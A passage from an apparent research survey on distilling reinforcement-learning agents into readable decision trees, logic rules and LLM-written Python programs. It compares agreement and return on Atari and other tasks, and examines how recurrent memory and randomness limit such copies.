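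A trained network is a convenient teacher because researchers can query it as often as they like. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to turn an agent into a decision tree. An agent with a memory, like the maze runner, is harder to query because its action depends on earlier steps in the episode. To query it about a state the program reaches, researchers would have to feed it the program's whole episode up to that state. The program may also reach states that the teacher never encountered in training, where the teacher's actions may be poor.

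A small tree has a limited number of tests, and DAgger makes it use some of them on situations that arise only from the tree's own mistakes. This helps the tree play but may make it worse at explaining what the teacher normally does.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle moves while the ball is travelling away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore weight each state by how much the worst action would cost:

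w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher, and V(s) is the expected return from following the teacher throughout. Suppose the three moves in Pong have Q-values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 while the ball is far away, and 0.9, −0.5 and −0.8 just before it arrives. The weights are 0.1 and 1.7, so the second state counts 17 times as much. Bastani and colleagues call this method Q-DAgger. Their version for decision trees, VIPER, samples examples in proportion to these weights and uses CART to fit a tree to them.

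They show why this matters with a row of states in which the agent starts in the middle. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, moves down to collect a reward of, say, 300. The reward is 299.5 at the right end and zero at the left end. A program that always goes left differs from the teacher only at the move down, but it earns nothing. A program that always goes right differs at every step but the last and earns 299.5. Between these two programs, DAgger's count of mistakes favours the first, while Q-DAgger's weighting favours the second. The second program clearly plays better, but it is almost completely wrong as an explanation of the teacher.

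On Atari Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as input, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, for a score of 21. The smallest DAgger tree to do so had 7,967 nodes. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as the 769-node tree, scored 20.

Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in trials. A tree divides the possible states into a finite number of regions with straight edges, and the ball moves in straight lines, so a solver can check every case using linear inequalities. The solver had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which means the game never ends.

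The solver first found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge and the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues corrected this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof doesn't cover the original network, which did not fail on the counterexample, and nobody knows whether it fails on others.

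*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses similar information about how harmful a wrong action is, but does not query the teacher during training. It fits a linear policy, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, to a fixed set of recordings that include the teacher's estimated value for each action. The fitting balances choosing actions that the teacher values highly with matching the teacher's action probabilities. On a pendulum task, adding the teacher's values to the probability matching raised the average return and made it more consistent. On a task in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, matching the probabilities was enough. For a trading agent, the method found a rule that buys when the best price level has more volume on the buying side than on the selling side, and sells in the opposite case. The rule makes a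 profit only because the simulation has no transaction costs.

### Trees short enough to read

A person can follow one path through a tree of 769 nodes but can hardly read the whole tree. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues wanted trees short enough to read that still play well. Their system, INTERPRETER, takes its input from OCAtari's lists of objects. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), a larger comparison of distilled policies, also uses these lists.

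INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong or the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, this reduces 172 features to 54. INTERPRETER also merges actions that have the same effect.

It then adds the difference between every pair of features, so a single test can compare two objects. For example, one test of `Player.y - Ball.y` can determine whether the paddle is above the ball. If each height has n possible values, a tree that tests the two heights separately needs at least 2n − 1 leaves to express this exactly, because the boundary between yes and no becomes a staircase and each step needs its own leaves. That is 19 leaves for 10 possible heights and 199 for 100. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves more generally that for a slanted boundary in d dimensions, with B threshold values per feature, the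 number of single-feature rules grows at least in proportion to B^(d−1).

One reason to remove constant features first is to reduce the number of differences. Seaquest's 172 features would produce 14,706 differences, while the 54 left after removal produce 1,431.

Next, INTERPRETER runs DAgger, using Q-DAgger's weights when the teacher provides values for its actions. It fits ten trees, collecting 10,000 game steps before each one, and keeps the tree that plays best. Kohler and colleagues limit the number of leaves, so a program with about 64 nodes has 32 leaves and 31 tests. INTERPRETER then turns each test into a Python `if` statement and each leaf into a returned action, merging branches where it can.

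One of the printed programs plays Pong with a score of 15.5. The agent's paddle is on the right of the screen, and in plain English the program is:

- If the paddle is well above the ball, move up if the ball is far to the left. Otherwise, move down if the gap is very large and stay still if it is not.
- If the paddle is not well above the ball and the ball is on the opponent's side, move up if the opponent's paddle is low and down if it is not.
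- If the paddle is not well above the ball and the ball is on the agent's side, move up or stay still, depending on the ball's position and the gap between it and the paddle.

This program is short enough to follow by hand, but parts of it are odd. The first rule can move the paddle away from the ball, and the second ignores the ball's height. Kohler and colleagues later edited the program's test of the opponent's paddle.

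### How well the short trees play

Kohler and colleagues tested INTERPRETER on eight Atari games, on simple control problems and on simulated robots. They measured each program's return as a fraction of its teacher's:

| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Asterix, Pong, Space Invaders | programs with as few as 16 nodes can outscore the teacher |
| All eight Atari games | with 64 nodes, programs match or beat the teacher in six |
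| Tennis | no program with 16 to 64 nodes matches the teacher |
| HalfCheetah and Swimmer (robots) | programs match the teacher |
| Walker2d and Hopper (robots) | programs fail to control the robot |

In Tennis, the player changes ends, and the teacher has a different strategy on each side of the net. Two 32-node programs, one for each side, did better together than a single 64-node program. Dividing the game by hand improved on what CART had found, so the size of the tree was not the only problem. On Walker2d, where the agent has to make a two-legged robot walk, Kohler and colleagues found the teacher too complex for even their larger trees.

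Kohler and colleagues also removed parts of INTERPRETER to see which ones mattered. Without the differences, no tree came close to its teacher on the Atari games, even with many nodes. This fits the staircase calculation, because many useful tests in these games compare the positions of two objects, or one object's position now and a moment ago. Removing constant features also helped considerably, partly because runs on some of the larger games ran out of memory without this step, and they counted those runs as random play.

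On Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size did about equally well with and without Q-DAgger's weights, which contradicts the large advantage that Bastani and colleagues reported. Bastani and colleagues' teacher estimated the value of each action, while Kohler and colleagues had to use the logarithms of their teacher's action probabilities. Their trees could also test differences between features, and they limited the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so the weighting may still help when the trees test single features and the teacher estimates action values well.

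### A higher score is not a closer copy

The Atari results show that short programs can play well, but not that they play like their teachers. If two policies without randomness chose the same action in every state they reached, they would have the same expected return. A program that reliably outscores such a teacher must therefore disagree with it somewhere. (A teacher that picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities is different, because a program that always takes the most likely action can earn more without disagreeing about which action is best.)

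Equal returns do not show that two policies agree, either. Garrido-Merchán uses a formula that gives the exact relationship for a teacher without randomness:

J(teacher) − J(program) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d(s) A(s, a_T(s)).

J is the expected discounted return, and d(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in state s, with early steps counting for more. A(s, a_T(s)) is how much the program would gain by taking the teacher's action once in that state and then returning to its own policy, which is zero wherever the two agree. The returns can be almost equal because disagreements are rare, frequent but harmless, or a mix of good and bad ones that cancel out.

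Agreement is a more direct measure of how close the copy is, but a high percentage can be misleading for long episodes. If disagreements are independent, these are the chances of matching every move:

| Agreement per step | 50 steps in a row | 1,000 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 8% | 5 in 10²³ |

In practice, disagreements between a program and its teacher tend to cluster. A program that differs from its teacher only in one rare situation may match it completely in most episodes. But a single disagreement can also lead the program into states where it agrees with the teacher much less often than it did on the teacher's own episodes.

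*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports both agreement and return for Atari agents, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, a simple statistical model agreed with its teacher 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the teacher. Return alone can therefore mislead about which model is the closer copy, at least when closeness is measured by agreement.

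Some disagreements between the program and the policy don't affect the game. In Pong, "left" and "left and fire" both move the paddle down, so a program that confuses them still makes the right move. Dispoto and colleagues deliberately designed an extreme case, a pendulum task in which about four of the 100 actions produce nearly the same force. Measures of agreement should count such actions as one, and the low figure for Road Runner may be partly due to counting them separately.

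A program can also agree closely with an agent without explaining its behavior. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits decision trees and simpler models to the states that Atari agents visit, without DAgger's extra rounds, and compares both agreement and return. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout its recorded episodes. A program that always returned this action would agree with the agent 100% of the time in those episodes, but would not explain how the agent responds to ghosts. The fitted models are also hard to interpret because a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and a reader can learn little about the game from a test of feature 12.

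### Rules in logic

Logical rules are another readable form for a policy, besides decision trees. In the 2026 warehouse study discussed earlier, Veronese and colleagues used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each recorded step becomes a list of facts about what the agent is carrying and what is nearby. The solver then looks for the shortest set of rules that implies the action the agent took at each step and no other action.

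The rule sets are small. Veronese and colleagues print ten rules for a warehouse agent. For a game where two agents guard a landmark and a third tries to reach it, they print two rules for a guard and five for its opponent. The earlier figure of almost 30% for the warehouse rules is an average over actions with very different results. The rules for picking up or putting down a shelf improved greatly during training, but those for moving barely did. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to describe because an agent can reach the same position in several ways, for example by turning left three times instead of right once.

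They judge the rules to be of high quality, but some look accidental. Under one rule, an agent carrying the right shelf moves forward if another agent is anywhere in view to the east. When they applied the rules to larger warehouses, the rules implied a smaller share of the agents' actions, although the share stayed fairly high for picking up and putting down shelves.

These rules can imply several actions at once or none, so they cannot play the game without another way to choose an action. Garrido-Merchán avoids this by ordering the rules in a program written in the logic language Prolog. The program follows the first rule that applies, and the last rule has no conditions, so the program always chooses exactly one action. Its agreement with the teacher is therefore well defined.

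In a small game with a key and a door, Garrido-Merchán recorded the teacher's action in all 16,944 reachable states, which made DAgger and sample-based estimates of agreement unnecessary. In a similar game on an 8 by 8 grid, the method produced a program of nine rules. The same program worked on unseen grids, with typical returns of 0.947 on a 6 by 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 by 16 grid. Decision trees that tested absolute positions did as well on the original grid but scored zero on the others. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the program's vocabulary, which describes how objects relate to each other, and not to the choice of logic over trees. INTERPRETER's differences are a limited way of describing such relations.

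The logic programs did worse on tasks where the input is a few continuous measurements. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they scored lower than decision trees in all 15 runs.

In the key-and-door game, a final stage edits the program's rules and keeps every edit that raises the return. When the teacher had received only limited training, the edited program outscored it in all 15 runs. The edits improve the policy, but each one that changes an action makes the program a less accurate description of the teacher.

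### Which studies measure agreement

Many studies of copied policies report only how well the copy plays:

| Study | Environment | Size of the copy | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Atari Pong | 769 nodes | not reported |
| Kohler and colleagues | eight Atari games | 16 to 64 nodes | return only |
| Dispoto and colleagues | pendulum, car, trading | one weight per feature and action | not reported |
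| *SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* | Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner | statistical model, tree | 82.9%, 54.7% |
| Veronese and colleagues | warehouse | 10 rules | rules imply about 30% of actions |

Kohler and colleagues report perfect agreement in one case outside games, a program that decides how much fertiliser to give a simulated crop. But its teacher was a human expert's rule to fertilise on three fixed days, so a short program matching it was bound to exist. There is no comparable evidence for their game-playing networks.

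Recent work on practical control problems more often measures agreement with the teacher, and its trees are often larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures agreement on 20,000 examples not used for fitting, which is a better check than reusing the training examples. Its trees have about 1,800 tests at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. A reader can trace one decision through at most 15 or 20 tests, but nobody could keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens such trees and tracks the reward after each cut. This can show how much of a tree is needed to play well, but a branch that doesn't affect the reward may still be needed to predict the teacher.

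*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that a tree with 199 nodes chose the same action as its teacher in 78.3% of test states, and that when the two differed, the tree's action was almost always among the top few candidates. However, a single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same switching action, so a program that returned only that action might agree with the teacher nearly as often. We would need that program's agreement rate to judge how much the other 99 leaves add.

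## Programs written by language models that play the games directly

Every copy in the previous section needed a teacher to imitate. Since 2025, several groups have had a language model write a program that plays for points, without a teacher. CodeT5 had to learn the maze language from random programs, but newer models can already write good Python and were trained on a lot of text about Atari games. Although that knowledge helps them write strong players, it becomes a problem when someone asks them to explain a particular agent, because they may describe how the game should be played rather than how that agent plays it.

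### Write, play, revise

The basic loop has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the observations and actions, and writes a Python function that turns an observation into an action.
2. The function plays an episode.
3. The model receives its own code, a record of the play and the score, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the researchers keep the best version.

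The language model's weights never change, and the finished program plays without it.

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, ran this loop for 20 rounds on each of three games, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model and OCAtari's object lists as the input. The model could accept only a limited amount of text, so the record of play was limited to 400 steps of Pong, 300 of Breakout and 15 of Space Invaders. They therefore also ran each version of the program for about 4,000 steps and gave the model the score with a short comment, such as advice to improve the paddle's position. The Pong program scored at most 7 points when the short records were the only feedback, but reached the maximum of 21 when the model also received the scores and comments from the longer games.

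They compared the best programs with published results for DQN and PPO, two standard algorithms for training networks:

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.59 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.47 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,668.67 |

The programs took 36 to 91 minutes to develop and the networks took 2 to 27 hours, although a faster implementation can train a network to score about 450 points in Breakout in 33 minutes.

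Some of the strategy came from people, whose instructions for Breakout list the value of each row of bricks and recommend opening tunnels to the top. The model inferred other facts from the record. When Kuang and colleagues withheld the position of the right-hand wall, the model placed it at x = 152, where the ball was moving right on one step and had turned back on the next.

### Breakout from 387 to 864 points

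Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, gave the language model much more freedom. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, could design its own experiments, keep logs, inspect videos of failures and write tests to protect what already worked. Its first Breakout program scored 99. Later versions improved as follows:

| Main change | Score |
|---|---|
| Predict where the ball will land and move there | 387 |
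| After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side of the landing point | 507 |
| When the ball is low and fast, aim only three steps ahead of it | 839 |
| Late in the game, reduce the sideways aim as the ball gets close, and correct for the paddle's delay | 864 |

At 387 points, the program could return the ball indefinitely, but the ball was stuck in a loop where it hit no more bricks. The sideways aim knocked it out of the loop. The program's final score was 864, the maximum, in all three test episodes.

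Codex wrote the experiment notes, so these reasons are a language model's account of its own edits. Weng also published settings that reproduce the scores of 387, 507 and 839 by switching the changes off, which is better evidence. The last improvement, to 864, is less certain because its settings also allow four times as many steps.

Weng then ran the same procedure without human hints on 57 Atari games, three times per game with the screen as input and three times with the console's memory, for 342 runs in total. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, the median across games after about 9.7 million game steps was 0.81 for programs that used the screen and 0.59 for those that used memory. Two implementations of PPO reached about 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps. The programs' median rises to 1.18 if each game counts only the best of its six runs.

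Results on individual games often differed widely from the median. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Skiing, and on Tennis, where Kohler and colleagues' small trees had failed to match their teacher.

### Aiming at where the ball will be

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest example of a single revision. The system gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities, and lets it revise its program once after each episode, for up to 20 episodes. One of its early Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept it still when the two were within 8 pixels of each other, and lost by 8 points. In the record of play, the paddle repeatedly arrived late.

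The next version changed two numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target height | `ball.y` | `ball.y + 5 * ball.dy` |
| Stay still if the gap is within | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |

Here `ball.dy` is the ball's vertical movement per step, and heights increase down the screen. Suppose the ball is at height 100, the paddle is at 102, and the ball is moving down 3 pixels per step. The old program keeps the paddle still until the fourth step, when the ball has reached 112. The new program predicts a height of 115 and moves the paddle down immediately. The new program won its first game by 18 points.

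The two changes came together, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the prediction. The idea of predicting was also already in the prompt for every game, which warns that a program that acts on the current positions of objects will act too late, and recommends using velocities. The model may have learned from the record where to apply this advice.

The revised program is still crude because it ignores the walls. If the ball is at 185 and moving down 4 pixels per step, the program predicts 205. But the ball would bounce off the lower wall, which is at 190 in Kuang and colleagues' program, and end up at 175. Their program accounts for the bounce by reflecting the predicted height at the wall.

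Ahmed and colleagues tested their programs on six Atari games. The programs beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six, and beat PPO trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The longer-trained PPO did better on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Each program score is the median of the best episodes from three runs, so the scores include some luck. Most revisions did not help. Of the 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in the same run.

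### Strong play without a teacher

Playing strength is a much weaker objection to readable programs than it was in 2023, at least for games in which a list of objects contains what a player needs. At that time, it was reasonable to doubt that a readable program could play a whole Atari game as well as a network, because Eberhardinger and colleagues' searches could match at most 50 consecutive moves and the Pong tree that won every point had 769 nodes. The Pong program from Ahmed and colleagues needs only a few lines of logic.

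The researchers selected the programs for their scores, without using any network's moves, so these results do not show that a program can explain a network. The Pong program, for example, ignores the opponent's paddle, whereas the trained agents that Blüml and colleagues studied use it.

A program can score points without containing a general rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player crosses hazardous rooms to collect keys, one of Weng's runs scored 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 macro-actions (short series of moves). The sequence lasts 1,769 steps and hardly responds to what happens on the screen. Weng warns against reading it as a general policy for the game.

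The route works because the game was set to carry out every action exactly as chosen. MinAtar repeats the previous action with probability 0.1. If each macro-action were a single held move, the route would have 85 changes of move, and with that probability the chance that all of them happened on time would be 0.9⁸⁵, or about 1 in 7,800. Some delays would be harmless, but the program could not correct the others.

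As an explanation, such a program would pass a replay test perfectly, because it is a recording. Python programs can count steps, which the maze programs cannot do, so we learn even less about them from a replay test.

### Asking a language model to explain recorded moves

A language model's description can be wrong even when it is describing its own code. The best Breakout program in Kuang and colleagues' study contains a comment about aiming for the closest gap in the bricks, a well-known strategy that the instructions recommended. The code does move the paddle under a gap while the ball is still up among the bricks. But once the ball comes down, the code targets the predicted landing point, plus or minus 3 pixels, regardless of where the gaps are.

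A trained network has no source code to check the description against. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* studies this problem using agents whose real reasons for acting are known. Two agents, a medic and an engineer, move through 20 rooms containing victims and rubble. In the "Rescue" version, they help victims and clear rubble as they find them. In the "Search" version, they explore every room first. In the "Fixed" version, they ignore the victims and rubble and follow a set path.

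GPT-4 had to explain the agents' moves given either the relevant path through a decision tree fitted to the agent, a sample of recorded observations and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour. For Rescue and Search, the table covers ambiguous states, in which both versions make the same move now but different moves next. Each figure comes from 20 cases that an expert checked by hand.

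| Information about the agent | Rescue strategy identified | Search strategy identified | Fixed strategy identified | Fixed agent's next move predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree path | 90% | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded moves | 60% | 0% | 5% | 65% |
| None | 70% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

When given recorded moves, GPT-4 always described the Search agent as a Rescue agent. Its 60% score for the real Rescue agent is therefore not evidence that it learned anything from the recording, especially since it did slightly better without one.

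A prediction test showed that the explanation of the Search agent was false. GPT-4 predicted that agent's next move correctly only 5% of the time when given recorded moves, compared with 90% when given the decision-tree path. But the same test was misleading for the Fixed agent. From recorded moves, GPT-4 noticed that the agent moved north and south, and it continued the pattern fairly well without ever identifying the reason for it. The decision-tree path produced far better explanations for this agent but worse predictions, so ranking the two methods by how often the predictions matched the agent's moves would have put the method with the worse explanations first.

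The 29 participants in one study could not reliably identify false statements in the explanations. Some knew that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of a different agent.

GPT-4 is an old model, and these agents were hand-written rules, so current models might do better. But newer models still sometimes answer from prior knowledge. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what each had learned to do. In 47 of 56 runs on networks trained on simple control tasks, it named the well-known benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

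In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo written descriptions of 50 episodes from each of several maze agents. The model's summaries described a random agent as unstructured and noted that an agent with a 3 by 3 view reacted only to nearby objects. Experts who had watched videos of the agents accepted about 84% of the points in the summaries, but all of them rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

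The task was easier than explaining a single move. The descriptions included the running score, which stayed near zero for the random agent. They also covered only what each agent could see, which would have revealed the small view. The experts judged only outward behaviour, and Admoni and colleagues did not test whether the summaries predicted new moves.

Another approach is to give the language model information from inside the agent's network. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave the model estimates of how strongly each input had influenced the agent's choice. Ordinary step-by-step prompting still often produced faulty reasoning. Criticising and revising their own answers helped larger models, and additional training helped smaller ones. The paper's fidelity measure compares an explanation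 with the same estimates the model received, so a high score does not show that the estimates describe the network accurately.

### Testing for prior knowledge

An explanation written as a program is easier to test than a paragraph, because anyone can run it on new states. Jha and colleagues had language models write programs for agents that followed ten hand-written scripts, some of them arbitrary, such as walking in an L-shape. After 20 steps of observation, the weighted programs predicted the next ten moves in a different grid better than the competing methods, without refitting. They were less accurate there than in the original grid. So language models can recover some odd routines from behaviour. It probably helps that the grid has no single obvious goal to suggest a sensible strategy.

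Rahmani and colleagues tested the accuracy of reconstructions more strictly, but their test does less to rule out reliance on prior knowledge. They scored each program on games held back from the model, using a distance that gives partial credit for similar actions. No model removed at least 99% of the initial distance for more than 7 of the 75 targets. But the targets were programs written by other language models and chosen as the strongest players in each game, so a model that guessed at sensible play would often have been close.

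A simple control would show what a model learned from the teacher's recorded moves beyond what it already knew. The model first writes a program B from the rules of the game alone, then a program ρ from the recorded moves. The control measures how often ρ agrees with the teacher in new states where B does not. If B already matches the teacher in 90% of states, a model that ignored the recording and wrote B again would score 90% on ordinary agreement but zero on this measure.

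The search-and-rescue experiment included such a baseline, in which GPT-4 received no information about the agent. Nobody seems to have reported one for programs that a language model fitted to a trained game-playing network. Researchers could also disguise the game by renaming its objects, since names like "ball" and "player" make Pong easy to recognise.

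## What the network computes that a program of its behaviour leaves out

Researchers who search for a program, fit a decision tree or ask a language model for an explanation mostly work from the teacher network's observations and moves. Between an observation and a move, a network may use information from earlier steps, choose at random, keep track of a goal or compute a plan. A program can leave all of this out and still match many of the moves. The omission sometimes limits how many it can match, but it is much harder to detect when it makes no difference to the moves.

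### What the maze runner remembers

The maze runner in the replay studies has a memory that the programs fitted to it lack. Its training settings come from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, where the agent uses an LSTM, a common type of network that passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. That work builds on the code of *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), which describes a very similar maze agent with an LSTM that seems to have 256 units.

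The agent probably needs its memory because of how it explores. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, according to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which is to keep one hand on the left wall. In a maze without loops, this eventually visits every corridor. For an agent that turns in place, the rule is:

1. If the cell on the left is open, turn left and then step forward.
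2. Otherwise, if the way ahead is open, step forward.
3. Otherwise, turn right.

The "and then" in the first line requires memory. Suppose the agent walks north to a junction with openings to the north, south and west, and the western corridor is a dead end. These are its moves at the junction:

| Situation | Facing | Move |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives from the south | north | left |
| It has just turned | west | forward |
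| It comes back from the dead end | east | left |
| It has just turned | north | forward |

In the first and last rows, the agent is in the same cell and faces the same way, so it receives the same observation. It turns left the first time and goes forward the second. A program without memory has to make the same move both times. If it turns left, it walks back into the dead end and repeats this forever. If it goes forward, it never explores the western corridor. To get both moves right, the program would only need to remember whether it has just turned left.

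The agent's behaviour is consistent with the left-hand rule, although Eberhardinger and colleagues don't test whether it follows the rule. The agent turns left very often, and three left turns can replace the right turn in the third line. The rule would also explain why their 24-step program needed a strange extra condition for turning left when the way ahead was open.

The programs may also have received less of the maze than the network did. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports an observation of 147 numbers, which fits a 7 by 7 patch with three numbers per cell. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the same experiment with a 5 by 5 patch and 75 numbers. If the imitated agent saw the larger patch, the programs would have received only 25 of its 49 cells. The smaller patch is more likely, since it matches the patches in the recordings.

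### Whether it also acts at random

The maze runner's network gives each move a probability, and during training the agent draws its move from these probabilities. After training, researchers can let the agent keep drawing moves this way or make it always take the most probable one. Eberhardinger and colleagues write in 2024 that they sample state-action pairs from the policy, which could mean either method, and they don't specify which in their 2023 conference paper.

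The amount of randomness is probably small. PPO, the training algorithm, often includes a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, but this agent's settings set it to zero. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* also reports that its maze agents became more decisive during training. Still, one random left turn in a 24-step recording can lead a search to add a test of an irrelevant cell, because the search has to reproduce that turn too.

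### The memoryless ceiling

Suppose a recording contains the same observation 100 times, and the agent went forward 70 times and turned left 30 times. A program without memory or randomness makes the same move every time, so it can match at most 70 of the agent's moves. A missing word in the language similarly limits how many moves a program can match, but here the missing information is about the past.

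The same formula covers a whole recording, with each observation contributing the count of its most common move:

| Observation | Forward | Left | Most that a program can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 165 of 200 |

The ceiling is 165/200, or 82.5%, so a program that agreed with the teacher on 80% of these steps would be close to the best possible. If the ceiling were 100%, 80% would be a poor result.

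Observations that seldom recur inflate this estimate. If the true split is 70 to 30, the estimate averages 79% with two visits and 71% with ten. To correct for this, one can find the most common move for each observation in half of the episodes and count how often it matches the other half. This second estimate tends to be too low, because no fixed choice of moves can beat the true ceiling on average. For observations that occur in both halves, the true value should lie between the two estimates. Eberhardinger and colleagues report no such ceiling, so we cannot tell how many of their programs' failures come from the search and how many from the lack of memory.

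The ceiling does not show whether memory or chance is responsible. Splitting the counts by the previous move helps. Suppose the 100 visits to observation A divide like this:

| Previous move | Forward | Left |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 2 | 28 |
| left | 68 | 2 |

A program that also receives the previous move can match 28 + 68 = 96 of the 100. Most of the variation therefore came from memory, and adding one input to the language would capture it. If the split had stayed at 70 to 30 in both rows, the cause could have been chance or something before the previous move. Researchers with access to the network can tell which by holding its memory fixed and reading the probabilities.

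When a program and an agent disagree because the agent acts randomly, their rate of agreement is a misleading measure. If an agent goes forward with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3, a program with the same probabilities describes it perfectly, but their sampled actions match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A program that always goes forward matches 70% of the time, even though it wrongly describes the agent as never going left. It would be better to compare the probabilities themselves.

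### Turning a memory into a list of states

Knowing the previous move is enough for the left-hand rule, but other agents may remember more. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to convert a network's memory into a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an action attached, and each observation moves the machine to its next state. For Atari games, the method works as follows:

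1. Train a network with a memory, here one of 32 units, to play the game.
2. Record its memory and its processed observations during play. Train two small networks to compress these into codes made of −1, 0 and +1, and to restore the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the two small networks into the player, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If it now plays worse, train it further to match its original action probabilities.
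4. Run it, list every code that occurs, and record which code follows which.
5. Merge states that always lead to the same actions, whatever the agent observes next, and merge observations that have the same effect.

With 64 units in the memory code, there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible codes. In Pong, fewer than 400 occurred, and merging reduced them to three or four. Koul and colleagues tried four code sizes for each game:

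| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Kinds of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine has one state for each of the game's three actions, and the current observation alone determines the next state. The agent has a memory but doesn't use it to choose its moves, so a program without memory could copy its behaviour completely.

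In Bowling and Freeway, the machine's actions do not depend on what is on the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it. The game was set to run without randomness, so a fixed routine could score well. A program fitted to this agent's observations and moves would probably give the wrong explanation for the moves. Because the screen changes in step with the routine, a search could find a test such as "if the ball has reached this column" that gives the right move every time, even though the agent ignores the ball.

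The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders come from rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press fire to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine fails to do this, and the game times out. The codes had not preserved the information needed for this situation, which is rare in the recordings even though half the score depends on it.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on small artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. It recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 runs, and in the other it produced a machine with 50 states when 10 were enough. This method gives better evidence about mechanism than a replay test can, because the states come from the network's own memory. But the extra training in step 3 changes the network, so the machine may describe the altered version better than the original.

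The machine is also hard to read. Its ten kinds of Pong observation are unlabelled codes, and someone has to work out which screens produce each one. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging can make this worse by joining states that mean different things. Suppose one state stands for "the ball is moving away" and another for "the ball will miss me", and the agent stays still in both. If both states also lead to the same later actions, the merged machine predicts every move correctly but no longer shows that the network distinguished the two situations. They therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified it only in ways that kept the policy's main decision points, testing this on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

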